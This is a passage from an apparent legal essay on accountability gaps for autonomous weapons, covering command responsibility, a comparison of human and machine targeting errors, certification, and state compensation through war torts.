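Heller accepts that it may be impossible to prove a superior's state of mind the first time a subordinate commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon, but he points out that the same is true of a subordinate's first crime with any other weapon. Once the superior knows about one such crime, it is much harder to plead ignorance of the next.

Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, makes a similar argument about accidents in *Command Responsibility*. Miller holds that a weapon's unintended action is unforeseeable only the first time. The commander must then have the incident investigated, and may be criminally liable if she does nothing and goes on using the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias would often put her on notice before anyone is hurt, because a technical report, a press story or a mistake in a training exercise might be enough.

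Zamani is more doubtful. He thinks it is hard to say what commanders "should have known", because they often lack the technical knowledge to foresee what these systems will do. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that technical ignorance is no excuse, since a reasonable commander learns what his weapons can do and does not use one whose behaviour he cannot reliably predict. Their argument fits a negligence standard better, because under that standard a commander can be convicted for failing to learn. It is harder to apply when even experts cannot explain the weapon. Miller concedes that investigators may be unable to find out why an AI system acted as it did, and says commanders would then probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

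The notice argument works well against a commander whose operators have already committed a crime. But the first incident with an autonomous weapon may well be an accident. A prosecutor could then use the argument to show that the commander should have expected another killing, but would still have to prove that a subordinate was guilty when it happened. Operators who had heard about the accident and carried on may have been reckless, which again would not be enough at the ICC, and operators whom nobody told are innocent. Miller does not say whose crime the commander would be responsible for.

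The trial judges in Orić made a related mistake. They found that Orić had notice of the violence against detainees, but not that he knew or had reason to know of Krdžić's criminal conduct. The Appeals Chamber called these "in law and in fact, distinct matters", though it accepted that a court may sometimes infer one from the other.

### Company officials and the gap Heller concedes

An unidentified culprit may also be a civilian who works for a defence contractor. Heller argues that if the culprit must be one of the company's programmers, a prosecutor could charge the officials who had effective control over them. The law allows this in principle. The ICTY applied the doctrine to civilian superiors too, and its appeal judges held that a superior can exercise control through intermediaries. A manager who can stop a software release, take a programmer off the project and report him to the police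 may well have enough control.

Heller supports this by citing a passage in which Buchan and Tsagourias say that programmers outside the chain of command can sometimes count as commanders. But they are discussing a programmer's control over a weapon, not a manager's control over programmers. They also limit this to "very exceptional" cases and exclude manufacturers and developers. Heller doesn't need the passage, because Article 28 expressly covers civilian superiors.

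The civilian mental standard is a bigger obstacle. A bug report shows that the software is faulty, but it falls far short of clearly indicating that an employee is committing a war crime. Timing may be another obstacle. Courts have required the superior to have control over the subordinates when the crime is committed, so a manager whose team broke up before the war began would be hard to convict.

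Heller concedes one responsibility gap specific to autonomous weapons. It arises when nobody can identify the guilty person and the group that person belongs to is outside any military or civilian chain of command. He calls this situation "very narrow" and thinks it hardly justifies banning the weapons.

A hypothetical case shows how a deliberate attack could leave no one to convict. During a war, a contractor hires six freelance programmers in different countries to update the recognition software of an army's drones. They share one login, and neither the army nor the contractor has any real power to supervise or discipline them. One of the six wants a relief convoy destroyed, so he labels its trucks as enemy vehicles, and a drone destroys the convoy without its operators suspecting anything. A message from the shared account proves that the change was deliberate, but investigators cannot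 find out who wrote it. The court cannot convict any of the six without knowing which one was responsible, and no one had enough control over them to be charged as their superior.

If the six freelancers were instead employees under a manager with real control over them, Heller's gap would disappear, because the prosecutor would have a superior to investigate. There might still be no conviction, since the manager would have done nothing wrong if he had no warning of the crime and reported it as soon as he learned of it. Heller notes that a prosecutor may also be unable to convict anyone when one of a group of soldiers executes a prisoner and the others refuse to say who did it. But unlike the freelancers, the soldiers have a commander with a duty to investigate.

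## Errors for which nobody can be convicted: machines compared with soldiers

Heller accepts that with autonomous weapons there will sometimes be no guilty person to find, unlike in the freelancers' case, where somebody was guilty but investigators could not tell who. He agrees with Jain that unexpected errors are inevitable, because an AWS works in surroundings too varied for its programmers to foresee and can adapt how it pursues the goals they set. He again responds by comparing the weapon with soldiers, who can also kill civilians without anyone being guilty.

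### Accidents and honest mistakes

Some of Heller's examples are accidents. A normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians. A bombardier aims at a military base, and an unexpected wind carries some of his bombs into a civilian area nearby. A soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot where he has seen only a few civilians, and dozens more arrive while the missile is in the air. None of the attackers expected the harm, so none of them has committed a war crime.

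In Heller's other examples, a soldier mistakes an ambulance for a tank, a drone operator mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters, and another soldier mistakes a child's stuffed animal for a grenade. Heller says that they would escape conviction even if their beliefs were grossly negligent. A soldier who fires at the ambulance without raising his binoculars may still honestly believe that it is a tank.

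The excuse may not cover a soldier who thinks the vehicle is probably a tank but realises that it may be an ambulance. He knows he is taking a risk, and a court that accepts recklessness as a basis for guilt could convict him. Hathaway and Khan, in *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), argue that some strikes governments call mistakes are war crimes for this reason.

Heller's parallel between machines and soldiers works well for a single attack, but the two differ over many attacks because an army may run the same software in all its drones. If the software confuses ambulances with tanks in low sun, many drones could make the same mistake on one evening, before anyone has the warning that would make the next launch reckless. Soldiers' mistakes are more varied, except when they all rely on the same bad intelligence. But an army can correct the software in every drone at once, which it cannot do with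 soldiers.

### How often soldiers err, and what happens to them

Heller cites two figures for human error. The legal scholar Gregory McNeal estimated that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 report by the research organisation CNA, attributes to misidentification about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan.

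These figures show that misidentification kills many civilians, but they don't show how often attacks go wrong, which we need to know to compare soldiers with machines. If an army wrongly killed civilians in ten of 10,000 attacks, seven times through misidentification, then misidentification would explain 70% of the incidents but would have happened in only 0.07% of the attacks. A machine that misidentified its target in 1% of attacks would be much worse than these soldiers.

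Hathaway and Khan had access to better records than most researchers. Khan, a journalist, sued the US Defense Department and obtained more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reports that airstrikes had harmed civilians in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged just over 200 of the reports credible. The *New York Times* also investigated at the sites of 60 incidents judged credible and about three dozen others.

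The military found that misidentification played a part in only 4% of the credible cases, but it was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites the newspaper visited. The difference suggests that the military often failed to notice that it had mistaken civilians for fighters, which is unsurprising because it usually relied on aerial video. Both figures are far below 70%, partly because they count incidents instead of deaths and cover different campaigns. Any human error rate used for comparison with a machine's depends heavily on who counted the errors.

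A more common problem was that the military did not know civilians were there. This was a factor in about a fifth of the cases in the military's files, and in incidents that accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths and injuries at the sites the newspaper visited. Better image recognition would prevent only some of these deaths. In March 2017 the US-led coalition bombed a "weapons factory" in Tabqa, Syria, using intelligence files that were ten and 28 months old. The building had been a bakery and food distribution centre, according to the same files. A drone with perfect image recognition would have hit the same building if somebody had given it the same target list.

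The files also contain a many hands problem that autonomous weapons did not cause. Planners predicted that a 2015 strike on a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, would kill no civilians, but as many as 70 people died. The air force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours reworking the target to make the damage estimate "executable". Hathaway and Khan observe that everyone can feel innocent after such a strike, because the analyst can blame pressure from the commander and the commander can blame the analyst's estimate.

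As far as Hathaway and Khan know, no court has held a US service member criminally responsible for mistakes of this kind in the counterterrorism campaigns. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined sixteen service members and concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

This record supports Heller's case, because critics who fear that machines will kill with impunity can't assume that soldiers are usually punished. But it doesn't show how many of the strikes involved no one a court *could* have convicted. If some of the people involved were reckless, they may have escaped conviction because prosecutors were unwilling to charge them, which a government could fix without changing the law. But when an AWS makes an error that nobody foresaw, prosecutors have no one to charge, even if they are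 willing.

### What a larger gap could mean

In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller propose six steps for comparing soldiers with machines. Researchers would first list the mental tasks needed to comply with each principle of IHL. They would then assess how well machines perform those tasks now and how much they are likely to improve, do the same for soldiers, and identify the combat situations in which each does better. In his 2025 reply, Heller reduces the six steps to three: assessing both as they are today, comparing them in specific situations, and forecasting how they will change.

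One of Trabucco and Heller's test cases is a real incident in Afghanistan. American soldiers saw people cutting grass with sickles in an area where insurgents had attacked before, and mistook the sickles for guns. They also mistook the grass cutters for men, because the women and girls had removed their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and wounded four, all aged between six and seventeen. Trabucco and Heller cite experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. A machine would not have this bias, and it would not be tired or afraid. But in 2022 they conceded that machines had trouble recognising objects in crowded cities and lagged behind people in judgement, and they called their own analysis "impressionistic".

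The responsibility gap also depends on how often somebody is guilty when an error occurs, so even a finished version of this research would not measure it. The following figures are invented. A "wrongful" attack here means one that would be a war crime if somebody had the required state of mind.

| | Soldiers, 1,000 attacks | Machines, 1,000 attacks | Machines, 3,000 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
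| Wrongful attacks | 50 (5%) | 20 (2%) | 60 (2%) |
| Share of these with nobody to convict | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Number with nobody to convict | 40 | about 20 | about 59 |

In 1,000 attacks by soldiers, 40 are wrongful attacks for which nobody can be convicted. If machines replace the soldiers in the same attacks, that number falls by half. But the share of wrongful attacks for which nobody can be convicted rises from 80% to 98%, because machines remove most of the errors for which a court could have convicted a soldier. If the army makes more attacks because it has machines, the number rises again and passes 40 at a little over 2,000 attacks.

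The share of errors for which nobody can be convicted is a poor measure by itself, since a weapon that made one unforeseeable error in a million attacks would have a share of 100%. But it matters for deterrence, because when 98% of errors carry no risk of prosecution, the people who build and launch the weapon have less to fear from being careless. Heller can't easily dismiss this, since he too argues that leaving crimes unpunished encourages more crimes.

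The total matters only if the machines cause extra attacks. If soldiers would otherwise have made all 3,000 attacks, they would have left 120 wrongful ones with nobody to convict, so the machines' 59 would be a large improvement. But there are reasons to expect some extra attacks. Heller himself thinks AWS will make it easier to go to war, and Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that AI increases the number of targets one operator can engage.

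### Errors that people and machines make together

The table has separate columns for soldiers and machines, but Bo argues in her reply to Heller that real errors can't be separated like this. People choose and label the data a targeting system learns from, and people approve the targets it recommends. A source told the Israeli magazine *+972* that officers using Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets, often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. If the man was a civilian, the system marked him wrongly, the officer wrongly approved him, and perhaps somebody had earlier misjudged which habits identify a fighter. Bo gives the example of a system that counts frequent changes of phone number as a sign that someone is a fighter. She also points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so nobody knows what the table's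 5% should be.

Heller answers that some states will use autonomous weapons simply to replace soldiers, citing Ukraine as an example. But he agrees that researchers should study people and machines working together, and he finds Israel's use of Lavender worrying. He thinks research is needed to find out whether such systems make people's decisions better or worse. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, does harm only when the machine is wrong. When it is right, the danger is that people will overrule it. He concludes that people should be involved in the decision if the weapon is untrustworthy and kept out of it otherwise.

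Somebody has to decide beforehand whether a weapon can be trusted. Heller's 2023 article proposes "meaningful human certification", which he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before a battle, people would choose a lawful target or type of target and make sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. He prefers this to requiring human control during the attack, because people think more clearly when rested, safe and not in a hurry. A controller who must approve each shot has most of the same problems as a soldier, and may be unable to keep up with a very fast weapon or a swarm.

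Bo doubts that tests can establish this, since a weapon's accuracy on sample data may not carry over to a new battlefield. Heller replies that armies can't train soldiers for every situation either. A machine can practise far more often than a soldier, and no exercise can give a soldier a realistic fear of death. He also says a state that wants to use an AWS must show that the weapon performs at least as well as soldiers. That is a demanding condition if states take it seriously, but outsiders will find it hard to check. Khan had to go to court to see how the US military had assessed errors made with its existing weapons.

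Certification would also affect who can be convicted. An official who approves a weapon leaves a record of what he knew, so if he hid a failed test, a prosecutor would have useful evidence against him. But if the tests went well, the operator can honestly rely on them, and an official who ordered too few tests was only negligent. Certification could therefore reduce the number of wrongful attacks but increase the share for which nobody is guilty, which is the effect shown in the table.

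### Changing the law

Bo also objects that Heller treats the existing gap as a fact of war. She thinks it exists partly because states wrote the law of war crimes to punish intended harm, and partly because they lack the will to deal with unintended harm. She wants the law to adapt. She thinks courts will probably focus less on whether someone meant to attack civilians and more on whether he failed to supervise the weapon and whether the risk was foreseeable. Heller's reply does not discuss these changes.

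If "foreseeable" means that a prosecutor must prove the operator himself foresaw the risk, the standard is a form of recklessness, and Bo's own 2021 article concluded that even this would miss most cases in which people and machines work together. To reach those cases, courts would have to ask what the operator *should* have foreseen, which means punishing negligence. The same rule would apply to the soldier who never raised his binoculars. Because it would reduce the gap for both soldiers and machines, it gives no reason to ban the machines, but it shows that the size of the gap depends on what states choose to make criminal.

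When Bo's reply appeared in May 2025, no prosecutor had tested these arguments, even in a case about AI that only helps people choose targets. A possible test came in March 2026, when an apparent US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls. Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, wrote in April that the investigation was continuing and nobody had confirmed whether AI played a role. She suspected that bad data had led to the strike.

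Unlike Bo, Crootof would not extend criminal law. She thinks nobody should face criminal liability for an act of war unless someone acted wilfully, which in her usage includes recklessness. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argues instead for strict liability, under which a state would owe compensation for serious violations of IHL by its autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault. The victims' families would not need to prove what any programmer or officer was thinking. She compares autonomous weapons with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured so many strangers by accident that courts developed modern tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs.

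Her later work extends the idea to war in general. In a second article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) says that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap", because nobody is liable for harm that is unintended and lawful. *Implementing War Torts* (2023) proposes an international route for compensating civilians harmed in armed conflict. This fits Heller's view that the gap is not specific to machines, although Crootof treats it as a defect to repair and not only as a standard of comparison.

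The wider version also avoids a difficulty with the first, which might exclude victims of honest and reasonable mistakes. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, describes villagers who flee towards an army base at night, carrying machetes for protection from the fighters chasing them. The base's defence system flags them as a threat, human sentries agree, and the commander orders an attack. Some scholars think that any attack on civilians breaks the rule against targeting them, however reasonable the mistake. Others think an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, and Pacholska finds modest support for this view in the case law. If the second view is right, the state owes the villagers' families nothing under existing law, and a scheme limited to violations of IHL would not help them either.

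Compensation would not satisfy a critic who wants punishment, but it would give armies a financial reason to reduce errors by both soldiers and machines. The main obstacle is that states would have to agree to pay, and in 2016 Crootof saw little sign that they wanted to. Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, report that civilians often receive nothing even when a state has acted unlawfully and already owes them compensation.
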